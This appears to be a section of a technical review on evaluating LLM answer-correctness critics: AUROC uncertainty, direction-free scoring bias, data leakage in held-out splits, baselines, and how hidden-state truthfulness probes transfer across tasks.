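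For an AUROC of 0.8 with 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so the standard error is about 0.045. The 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.89. Halving the standard error requires four times as many answers.

The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. With 95 correct answers and 5 incorrect ones, the total is still 100, but the standard error rises to 0.079. Even a large test of a very accurate generator can therefore give only a rough estimate of how well a critic finds the generator's errors.

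Detecting a difference between two critics can take hundreds of answers. Hanley and McNeil calculate that if two critics have true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.900, a test needs 176 correct and 176 incorrect answers per critic to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that each critic scores a separate set of answers. The test usually needs fewer if both critics score the same answers, because an unusually easy or hard sample affects both.

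### Several answers to one question

Hanley and McNeil's formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If the generator always gets a question wrong, a hundred answers to it add little information beyond the first ten. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that treating such answers as independent gives the wrong standard error.

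If each question has n answers and the correlation between their labels is ρ, the variance of an average such as accuracy is 1 + ρ(n − 1) times what it would be for independent answers. This factor comes from survey sampling, and *GYROval* (2026) calls it the design effect. With 100 questions, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 1,000 answers then give only as much precision as about 182 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.3 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

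Miller found an even larger difference on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error of the average score was 0.44 points before allowing for the shared passages and 1.34 points after.

AUROC needs a more general method, because its value depends on pairs of answers. The evaluator can use a bootstrap that resamples whole questions:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
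2. Keep all the answers to each question drawn, and compute AUROC or selection gain from them.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling single answers treats each answer to a question as new evidence about other questions, which usually makes the confidence interval for a pooled AUROC too narrow. Software such as *evalci* (2026) therefore resamples whole groups of answers.

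*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) used 2,000 question-level resamples to compare ways of detecting false answers. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one rival's. On one dataset, averaging AUROC over five test groups put one method first, with 0.731, but pooling the same predictions put another first, with 0.728 against 0.688. Such close rankings mean little, but overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good. A better test is to compute the difference between the two methods' scores in each resample and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero.

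More answers per question can't make up for too few questions. In an example from Miller where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, unlimited answers to each question would reduce the variance of the accuracy estimate by only two thirds. Methods that allow for grouped data also tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. Bulut's within-question test had thousands of solutions but only 22 problems, so its narrow interval around chance deserves some caution.

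### Choosing the direction after seeing the labels

Some evaluators compute AUROC on the test answers and report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This direction-free scoring makes even a useless critic appear better than chance.

With 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers, a useless critic's AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard error of 0.092. Direction-free scoring converts values below 0.5 to the same distance above it, so 0.43 becomes 0.57. The average distance from 0.5 is about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.07, which raises a useless critic's average score to about 0.57. More than a quarter of useless critics would score above 0.60 under this method.

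Choosing whichever scoring direction gives the higher AUROC inflates the result, especially when one class is tiny. With 2 correct and 62 incorrect answers to a question, a critic that scores answers at random averages about 0.67 instead of 0.5. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the inflation if the direction is chosen separately for each one, because every question then contributes at least 0.5.

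A permutation test shows how high a score can get by chance. The evaluator keeps the critic's scores fixed, shuffles the labels at random a thousand times, and repeats the whole calculation after each shuffle, including the choice of direction. For a within-question measure, the evaluator shuffles labels only among answers to the same question. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. With 20 answers in each class, about a fifth of shuffles reach a direction-free AUROC of 0.62, and about 3% reach 0.70.

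It is better still to fix the direction in advance, from theory or from other questions, because the right reference is then 0.5 again.

### Token-level signals under stricter evaluation

In the workshop paper *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, Chi (2026) applied these checks to signals that need no extra model calls. Most of these signals use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote 64 solutions per problem for 400 mathematics problems. The main analysis used hard problems with at least two correct and two incorrect solutions, which left 62 problems for Qwen and 64 for Llama.

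Chi computed AUROC within each problem, chose the better direction for each, and took the median. The twelve methods scored between 0.60 and 0.75, whereas token-level signals had appeared to exceed 0.80 in less controlled evaluations. Shuffled labels gave about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama, so the abstract of *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* puts the excess over these baselines at only 0.00 to 0.17.

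Chi then learned one direction for each score from other problems and applied it to the test problems. The path signature in the table summarises how entropy changes during a solution.

| Score | Qwen: better direction | Qwen: fixed direction | Llama: better direction | Llama: fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token entropy | 0.720 | 0.470 | 0.747 | 0.481 |
| First-token entropy | 0.726 | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.500 |
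| Mean entropy | 0.655 | 0.533 | 0.654 | 0.479 |
| Path signature | 0.602 | 0.595 | 0.673 | 0.597 |
| Useless score | about 0.60 | 0.50 | about 0.58 | 0.50 |

Final-token entropy fell from 0.72–0.75 to 0.47–0.48, slightly below chance. The path signature had looked no better than shuffled labels on Qwen's solutions, but it did best with a fixed direction. A user choosing an answer has to fix the direction before knowing which answers are correct, so the fixed-direction results are the ones that matter.

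The fall from above 0.80 is harder to interpret. Chi suggests that pooling answers to different problems had inflated the earlier values. But in Chi's comparison, the pooled AUROC of final-token entropy was 0.54 for Qwen and 0.57 for Llama, lower than the within-problem figures. This is probably because the within-problem figures benefit from choosing the direction separately for each problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

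Chi attributes the collapse of final-token entropy to low entropy indicating a correct solution on some problems and a confident mistake on others. The paper's other figures fit this explanation poorly. Reversing the original direction worked better on 76% of Qwen's problems and 94% of Llama's. If "reversed" means the same thing on every problem, a single reversed direction should have worked well for Llama.

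Another possible cause is the way Chi scored each solution, by comparing it with the remaining correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. Leaving out the solution being scored can create a false pattern. Suppose a problem has 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions, and a critic scores each one by the share of the other 39 that are correct. Every correct solution scores 19/39 and every incorrect one 20/39, so AUROC is 0, which becomes a perfect 1 under direction-free scoring. A permutation test detects this only if it repeats the leave-one-out step after each shuffle.

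Two results suggest that something similar happened here. When no solutions were left out, final-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.588 for Qwen and 0.579 for Llama, about the same as with shuffled labels. First-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.726, even though it should be nearly identical for all solutions to a problem, because the model computes it before the solutions differ. On either explanation, the study gives no good evidence that final-token entropy can be used to choose between solutions.

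Chi also tested P(True), in which the model judges its own solution. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) reached a direction-free AUROC of 0.911, far above the entropy measures, but reversing the score gave the better AUROC on 97% of problems. Chi gives no fixed-direction result for P(True), so the 0.911 doesn't show how well it would choose an answer in practice.

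## What counts as held out

Developers want to use critics on questions whose answers nobody has labelled. To find out whether a critic will work there, an evaluator has to test it on data that played no part in building it, which researchers call held-out data. Some held-out tests use new answers to questions the critic trained on, while others use an entirely new task.

### What can be new in a test

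The table runs roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| New in the test | What a good result supports | What the critic may still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to training questions | It can score more answers to those questions | Recognising the question |
| Questions from a training dataset | It works on more questions from that source | The dataset's topics, format or labelling method |
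| A dataset for the same skill | It doesn't depend on one dataset | Signs of error specific to that skill |
| A task | Some signs of error are common to several skills | Habits of one generator |
| A generator | It works on another model's answers | Mistakes that both generators make |
| Harder questions | It works where the generator fails more often | Mistakes that are still easy to spot |

A new task always brings a new dataset, new questions and new answers. Any of these can also come with a new generator or harder questions, and the strength of the test depends on the combination. For example, *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) moves a critic based on hidden states from one generator to another. Hidden states differ between models, so the paper first fits a linear mapping between the two generators' hidden states, using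 unlabelled answers from the new generator. The test questions are new but come from the training datasets. A good result therefore supports using the critic on a new generator when unlabelled answers from that generator are available, but not on a new task.

The word "task" can also mislead. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks, but each of its 444 "tasks" is a single problem from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In the table's terms, this is a test on new questions from a training dataset.

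Evaluators can exclude a task from a critic's training data, but they can rarely exclude it from the pretraining data of the underlying language model. A prompted judge may have been pretrained on a benchmark's questions and answers, so "held out" is a weaker guarantee for a judge than for a small probe.

### How splitting by answer leaks

Suppose a dataset has ten answers to each question, and the evaluator puts a random 75% of all answers in the training set. The chance that a question has answers in both the training and test sets is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or 94%. The critic therefore trains on labelled answers to nearly every test question. It can learn that the generator usually gets a certain question wrong, then give its test answers low scores without judging them.

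Sharma and colleagues measured this effect by splitting the same data by answer and by question. HARP applies a small neural network to last-layer hidden states, ACT-ViT uses hidden states from many layers and tokens, and LOTUS, their own critic, uses a compressed summary of such states. The table gives pooled AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to questions from NQ-Open and TyDiQA-GP. Each TyDiQA-GP question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

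| Critic | NQ-Open, split by answer | NQ-Open, split by question | TyDiQA-GP, split by answer | TyDiQA-GP, split by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.918 | 0.799 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| LOTUS | 0.911 | 0.793 | 0.947 | 0.879 |

Splitting by answer raised AUROC by 0.8 to 13.3 points for every critic, dataset and generator tested. It also changed the gaps between critics. On TyDiQA-GP, HARP leads ACT-ViT by five points with the leak but trails it by three without it. On NQ-Open, removing the leak shrinks LOTUS's lead over ACT-ViT from eight points to almost zero. Both splits give nearly the same numbers of training and test answers, so readers can't detect the leak from a paper's dataset sizes. HARP's published code splits by answer.

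The choice of questions may have made the leak worse. Training used only questions that the generator got right at least once, while the test also included all answers to questions it always got wrong. If this was true of both splits, as their similar sizes suggest, then under the split by answer, a question's presence in the training data was itself a sign that an answer to it might be correct. This could help explain why the largest increase was on NQ-Open, where Qwen got notably few questions right at least once.

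Splitting by question isn't always enough, because several questions can share a source. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested critics on questions about scientists. One neural-network critic's AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.904 when questions about the same person could fall on both sides of the split. Another critic's AUROC barely changed (0.908 and 0.917), so the amount of inflation depends on the critic as well as the data. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which used 1,138 financial questions about 278 documents, separating questions but not documents inflated AUROC by up to 0.03.

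A leak can also lower the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe for conflicts between a prompt and what the model has memorised. Its examples came in pairs with nearly the same text but opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer was 24%, well below chance. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 56%.

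Repeated measurements of one patient cause the same problem in medical research. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) examined models that detect Parkinson's disease from 195 voice recordings of 32 people. When the only change was to keep each person's recordings on one side of the split, AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.693, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise people. When the weighting of the two classes changed as well, AUROC fell to 0.780.

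### Leave-one-task-out testing

To test a critic on new tasks, an evaluator can leave out one task at a time. With mathematics, programming, medicine and history as the tasks, the procedure is:

1. Decide what counts as a task, and remove any question that appears in more than one.
2. Set mathematics aside, including all its questions, answers and labels.
3. Choose the critic's settings on the other three tasks. For each candidate setting, train on two tasks and test on the third, then rotate. Keep the setting with the best average result.
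4. Train the critic on all three tasks with that setting, and fix everything else that affects its scores or decisions.
5. Score the mathematics answers once, with the critic and with baselines that went through the same steps.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the other tasks set aside.

The rotation in step 3 makes the selection of settings resemble the final test. If the evaluator instead chose a layer by its results on new questions from all three training tasks, they could pick one that works only on those tasks.

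The layer, token position, any individual features, score direction, threshold, calibration and stopping point must all be fixed without using the held-out task.

Choosing the layer using the test answers can raise AUROC by several points. Sharma and colleagues used layers 15 to 23 throughout. With Llama-3.1-8B on TyDiQA-GP, layers 7 to 15 would have raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.856, but an evaluator could know this only from the test labels. To avoid this problem, the code-correctness study chose the layer inside the training part of each of 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 splits. The token position should also be chosen without the test labels, because reporting the best position on the test set uses them in the same way.

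Selecting features can inflate results much more. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also predicted Parkinson's disease from 22,277 measurements of gene activity in the blood of 59 people. When they used everyone's labels to choose the 50 measurements most strongly related to the disease, the AUROC was 0.998, but it fell to 0.711 when they chose them using only the training data. Picking the 50 most variable measurements, which requires no labels, gave chance-level results either way. A developer who picks a few informative neurons out of thousands risks inflating results in the same way.

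A confidence score that tends to be higher for correct answers on some tasks can tend to be lower for them on a new task. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested confidence scores for models that take text, images, audio and video. One score was self-consistency, the share of six sampled answers that agree with the most common one. For answers by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, its AUROC was between 0.563 and 0.723 on three groups of questions but 0.451 on audio questions. A developer who used the other groups to decide whether high or low scores predict correctness would do slightly worse than chance on audio. Using the audio labels to decide would raise the reported AUROC to 0.549.

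Thresholds and calibration depend on the base rate, which usually changes with the task. For their main calibration results, Ghinassi and colleagues rescaled each method's scores using the lowest and highest scores in the test set, which they acknowledge a user couldn't do. When they fitted the mapping on separate labelled answers, one method's calibration error fell from 0.632 to 0.013. Those answers came from the same groups of questions as the test, so even this result doesn't show how well the calibration would hold on a new task.

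Critics that need no training can still depend on tuned settings. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested ReDeEP, which combines measures of attention and other internal activity. On the Dolly dataset, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.500 with settings tuned on another dataset.

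The stopping point is where the generator stops writing or where the evaluator cuts the text before the critic scores it. In one test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin tried to hide the answer from the probe by cutting each GSM8K solution where the correct number first appeared, unless a final-answer marker came earlier. But the correctness label depended on the same number, so the length of the remaining text could reveal the label. Many answers were also labelled incorrect because the generator had reached its token limit. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of readable answers with a limit of 448.

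*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses the same split by question for training, calibration and choosing thresholds. A leave-one-task-out test likewise needs to use the same split by task for all three. If a developer changes the critic after seeing its results on a held-out task, that task has become part of development, and the developer needs a different held-out task to test the changed critic's performance on new tasks.

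### Baselines for transfer

An AUROC of 0.7 on a new task doesn't show that the critic can recognise errors there. The critic may have learned to give short answers higher scores, and short answers may also be more accurate on the new task. The evaluator should therefore train three baselines on the same tasks as the critic and test them on the same held-out answers. One should use only the question, one only the answer's length, and one only the generator's token probabilities.

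It also helps to train a second critic on the new task, to measure how much performance the first one lost in the transfer. In Sharma and colleagues' test with a new generator, the transferred critic scored about two to six points lower.

The code-correctness probe's AUROC of 0.881 is well above the 0.657 for prompt length alone. The probe still reached 0.842 after the study removed the part of each hidden-state entry that prompt length predicts linearly. Prompt length therefore explains little of the result, but it is a weak baseline, even among those that use only the question. LiveCodeBench grades its problems as easy, medium or hard, and the study doesn't report how well those grades predict success. Since the probe also uses only the question, its result supports only forecasting success on more LiveCodeBench problems.

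The reported margin of ±0.008 around the AUROC of 0.881 is also too narrow for a claim about new problems, because it covers only variation among splits of the same 444 problems. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a margin of about ±0.035, based on the 178 problems the generator solved and the 266 it failed.

Another model's hidden states can provide a much stronger question-only baseline. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a generator's own hidden states with probes on a different model's states for the same questions. The other model's states predicted the generator's correctness as well as its own states did for two of three generators on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so one model's states contain information about which questions another will get wrong. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered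 correctly, the generator's own states predicted its correctness modestly better, but on mathematics they had no advantage.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a probe looks impressive. In Kirin's GSM8K test, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.569 |
| Answer length | 0.687 |
| Length and token probabilities | 0.731 |
| Hidden states | 0.745 |
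| All of these | 0.797 |

Hidden states outperform token probabilities by 0.176, but outperform the combination of length and token probabilities by only 0.014. Adding hidden states to that combination raised AUROC by 0.066 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.112), so they contained some information that the combination lacked. However, these solutions had the flawed cut described above, which could affect both the length baseline and the probe.

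*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared two probes with a rule based only on length, and the rule scored higher than both in all 20 runs.

An untrained network is another useful baseline for probes. In *Confidently Wrong*, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.625. The random network had learned nothing about finance, so the probe must have used surface features of the text. A probe on the trained model therefore has to beat about 0.63, rather than the chance level of 0.5, before its score is evidence of anything the model learned.

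### Results for each task

Pooling answers from several tasks lets a critic score higher by recognising which task an answer came from. Dubanowska and colleagues found a clear case in RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked answers that contained unsupported statements. For answers by Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's AUROC for detecting these answers was as follows.

| Task | Share of answers with unsupported statements | AUROC |
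|---|---|---|
| Writing text from structured data | 86% | 0.395 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.636 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.577 |
| All three pooled | – | 0.732 |

The pooled figure is higher than the figure for any single task. A rule that flags every answer to the structured-data task and no others reached 0.712 without using the answers. Prompts for that task contain data in a distinctive format, and a linear probe on the hidden states could identify these prompts perfectly.

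Ghinassi and colleagues give a general reason not to pool groups of questions when computing AUROC. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to over 80% across their four groups, and most pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer came from different groups. A score could therefore get a high pooled AUROC just by being higher for the easier groups. Instead, they report an AUROC for each group and the plain average of the four.

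Averaging AUROC over groups instead of pooling all the answers changed some of the paper's comparisons. When the model MiniCPM-o was asked how likely its answer was to be correct, its stated probabilities had a pooled AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.650 for the paper's combined score. The averages over groups were 0.656 and 0.660. The stated probabilities lost their large lead, but the difference of 0.004 is too small to show that the combined score is better. Each question still contributed only one scored answer, so even the results for single groups don't measure how well either score chooses between answers to the same question.

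An average AUROC can also hide a failure on one task. Self-consistency averaged 0.593 for Gemini but was below chance on audio. A paper should list every task with its AUROC, its interval, and its numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If all the answers to a task are correct or all are incorrect, its AUROC is undefined, and the paper should list the task as untested.

Intervals computed by resampling a task's questions measure the uncertainty about that task. The uncertainty about how the critic would do on a new task also depends on how many tasks were tested and how much the results varied between them, and four tasks are a small sample even if each contains thousands of answers.

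Measures that depend on a threshold are especially hard to compare between tasks. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers of facial movements. Changing which people were in the test set changed the share of positive cases, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, varied about twice as much as AUROC. They recommend holding out whole datasets, which avoids assigning people to test sets arbitrarily and shows how a classifier performs on data from another source.

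### Selection gain on different tasks

The selection gain can be smaller on a new task even if the critic is just as good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because the gain also depends on the generator's accuracy. With N = 2 and a within-question AUROC of 0.8, the gain is 0.15 if the generator has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, but only 0.03 if it has a 95% chance. If a paper reported only the gains, readers could wrongly conclude that most of the critic's ability had failed to transfer.

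Evaluators should therefore report within-question AUROC and recovery alongside the gain for every task. With two answers per question, recovery is 60% in both of these cases. With more answers, recovery also varies with the base rate, even if the critic's ROC curve stays the same. The table shows this for a yes-or-no critic that approves 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 0.8.

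| Base rate | Gain, N = 2 | Recovery, N = 2 | Gain, N = 8 | Recovery, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 60% | 0.182 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 60% | 0.298 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.029 | 60% | 0.037 | 74% |

At N = 8, the critic's accuracy is close to the precision of a "yes", which is only 31% at a base rate of 0.1. Recovery could therefore fall from 74% on an easy task to 39% on a hard one even if the critic's true and false positive rates stayed the same. An evaluator can separate the effect of the base rate from a change in the critic's rates by also reporting recovery at N = 2 from the same samples, or by comparing the tasks on questions with similar base rates.

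## How probes on hidden states do on unseen tasks

A linear probe learns a direction in the space of hidden states and gives higher scores to answers that lie further along it. A probe trained on trivia questions should also detect errors in arithmetic if hidden states contain one general sign of correctness. If each skill has its own sign, a developer needs labelled answers from every new task. Probes require access to hidden states, so research on this question uses open models, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

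### Ten datasets and four models

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, including factual questions, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and film reviews. Each model generated one free-form answer per question, always using the most likely next token.

Orgad and colleagues first examined which token's hidden state a probe should use. Many earlier probes used the last token of the full answer. They used the last token of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and had a language model locate it. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models. Winobias tests whether occupational stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. The last row uses only the lowest logit (a token's raw score before conversion to a probability) in the exact answer, without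 a probe.

| Score | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: Math | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Winobias | Llama: Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

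The end-of-question probe uses a hidden state from before the model has written anything, and scored 0.72 to 0.82. With one answer per question, question difficulty could explain much of these scores. The exact-answer probe scored 0.06 to 0.23 higher. Some of that improvement probably comes from the answer itself, although a later hidden state might also give a better estimate of question difficulty.

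To test probes across datasets, Orgad and colleagues took each dataset in turn as the target and found the layer and token that worked best on it. They then trained probes at that layer and token on each of the other nine datasets and tested them on the target. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but this means little because the scoring was direction-free. The transferred probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the lowest-logit baseline. The exceptions were mostly between datasets that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and a set of questions about film roles, or Winobias and other tests of common sense. They concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

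Direction-free scoring and the use of target labels to choose the layer both favour the probes, which makes their failure to beat the baseline more convincing. This failure doesn't establish Orgad and colleagues' suggestion that the probes had merely picked up token probabilities, because two scores with the same AUROC can be wrong about different answers. Combining the scores would test whether they are.

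Orgad and colleagues also tested selection, but only on datasets the probe had trained on. They sampled 30 answers to each question and returned the one the probe scored highest. This improved accuracy on all three datasets. On TriviaQA, the gain was minimal for questions the model mostly got right. It reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer, alternated between a right and a wrong answer, or gave many different answers.

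The definition of the groups explains part of this pattern. A question counted as "consistently incorrect" if the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples, so a majority vote fails on such questions almost by definition. A random pick is a more useful comparison on these questions. A simple rule might also have done well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a same-task test in which a probe chose a correct answer from four on 34 of 39 questions, while a random pick would average 23. A selector using only surface features, such as length and whether the answer was complete, succeeded on 35.

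### Training on many datasets

A probe trained on one dataset may fail on others because no general signal exists, or because nothing in a single dataset favours a general signal over a local one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* by training probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks. They then measured accuracy on eight datasets from three other tasks (short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion), where guessing would be right half the time. The hyperplane in the title is the boundary between the answers a linear probe accepts and those it rejects. The mean-difference probe in the table uses the direction from the average hidden state of incorrect answers to that of correct ones.

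| Training data | Logistic probe | Mean-difference probe | Asking the model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| The same, plus related datasets | 71.4% | 69.5% | 66.1% | 76.1% |
| The same, plus the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% | 68.7% | 85.2% |

The logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 82.3% on new TruthfulQA questions and 28 points lower on the other datasets. Training on many tasks raised both probes to about 70%, which was better than asking the model. The variety of the training data mattered more than its quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Liu and colleagues tuned their settings only on the training tasks, so the test tasks were properly held out.

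The last two rows of the table are harder to explain by skill-specific signals. Adding other datasets for the same task raised the logistic probe's accuracy by only two points, while adding the test dataset itself raised it by eight more. If the missing signal were specific to a skill, related datasets should have supplied most of it, so much of it seems to be specific to individual datasets.

One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues took incorrect answers from the wrong options of multiple-choice questions or, for many datasets, from GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to write convincing false answers, rather than from their generator, Llama-2-7B. After fine-tuning on examples from a news dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model could identify false summaries with 99.4% accuracy. It more plausibly learned to recognise GPT-4's style than to check facts so well. GPT-4 Turbo probably supplied false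 answers for both training and test tasks, so style could also account for part of the 70%.

One advantage of this design over Orgad and colleagues' test is that the label doesn't depend on whether the generator can answer the question, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the results. But accuracy depends on a fixed threshold, so part of the fall from 82% to 54% may come from scores shifting up or down on new datasets rather than from worse ranking.

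### One direction or many?

The best evidence for a shared signal comes from statements that researchers collected, rather than from a generator's own answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. With Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about which countries cities are in.

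Both papers also report failures. In an early layer, Poulis and colleagues' probe for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because it scored nearly every true negated statement below the false ones. With direction-free scoring, this would have been a near-perfect result. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, but other failures remained. A probe trained to check how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 when there were five cities, while a probe trained on five reached 0.82. In Ying and colleagues' tests, probes trained on the five kinds of statement reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

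Detecting a false statement is probably also easier than detecting a generator's own mistake, because a generator with the right information would often have answered correctly.

The strongest evidence that the signals are separate for each task comes from probes tested on the generators' own answers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) ran a leave-one-task-out test on seven datasets. For every dataset, a probe trained on the other six had a substantially lower AUROC than one trained on the dataset itself. Combining the six separate directions also did worse than the dataset's own probe, even with weights fitted to the seventh dataset's labels. As in the 2024 results, transfer worked best between similar datasets, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open.

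Their geometric argument is weaker. They compared probe directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and called most pairs nearly orthogonal because the value was below 0.5. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The hidden states here have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would indicate considerable overlap.

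Ying and colleagues object that ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions in which hidden states barely vary. For probes with weights a and b, they use

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Where the test dataset's own probe is almost perfect, as it was here, another probe will do well if its scores correlate with that probe's scores. The measure also can't predict transfer in advance, since training the second probe requires labels from the new task.

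The main disagreement is over what joint training proves. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, including the sycophantic lies, and it did well on every one. They take this as evidence of a general direction that training on single datasets fails to find. But a probe can also do well on every training dataset by adding up local signals. Suppose correctness affects only the first entry of the hidden state on task 1 and only the second on task 2. A probe that adds the two entries can work on both tasks, but it is useless on a third task where correctness affects only the third entry. Only a test on a task left out of training can therefore distinguish a general signal from a sum of local ones. Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as joint training, which fits the local-signal explanation. Ying and colleagues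 also mention this explanation as a possible reason why using their general direction to alter hidden states didn't improve the model's answers.

### A transfer matrix for 25 tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran a much larger set of such tests in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They trained a probe on each of 25 reasoning tasks and tested it on the other 24, for a total of 600 task pairs for each of two models.

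To label the hidden states, the researchers recorded them while the model reasoned about a question step by step. They then gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer at once, and replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with one of the recorded states. If the model answered correctly, they labelled that state 1. The probe therefore predicts whether a hidden state can lead to the right answer, not whether the model's own answer was right.

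| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the training task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task, same type of reasoning | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Another task, different type of reasoning | 0.65 | 0.62 |

For each model, AUROC was above 0.5 in 587 of the 600 pairs, without reversing any scores. This updates the findings from 2024. Probes transfer better between similar tasks, but nearly three quarters of their advantage over chance remains when the type of reasoning changes. Arithmetic was the clearest exception, as Llama probes trained on it averaged an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types of reasoning.

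Mehrafarin and Konstas checked whether the probes had just learned which positions in the reasoning tend to have a label of 1. Control probes that could learn only this had an AUROC of about 0.51 on other tasks, so position explains very little. The probes could still be detecting question difficulty, because easy questions may have more states that lead to the right answer, and each AUROC pools the states from all of a task's questions.

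Mehrafarin and Konstas also report that changing one hidden state per question raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. Working out each change requires the question's correct answer, so this is not a selection gain. When they averaged the changes over all of a task's questions, accuracy stayed at 46%.

### Attention patterns inside and outside the training domain

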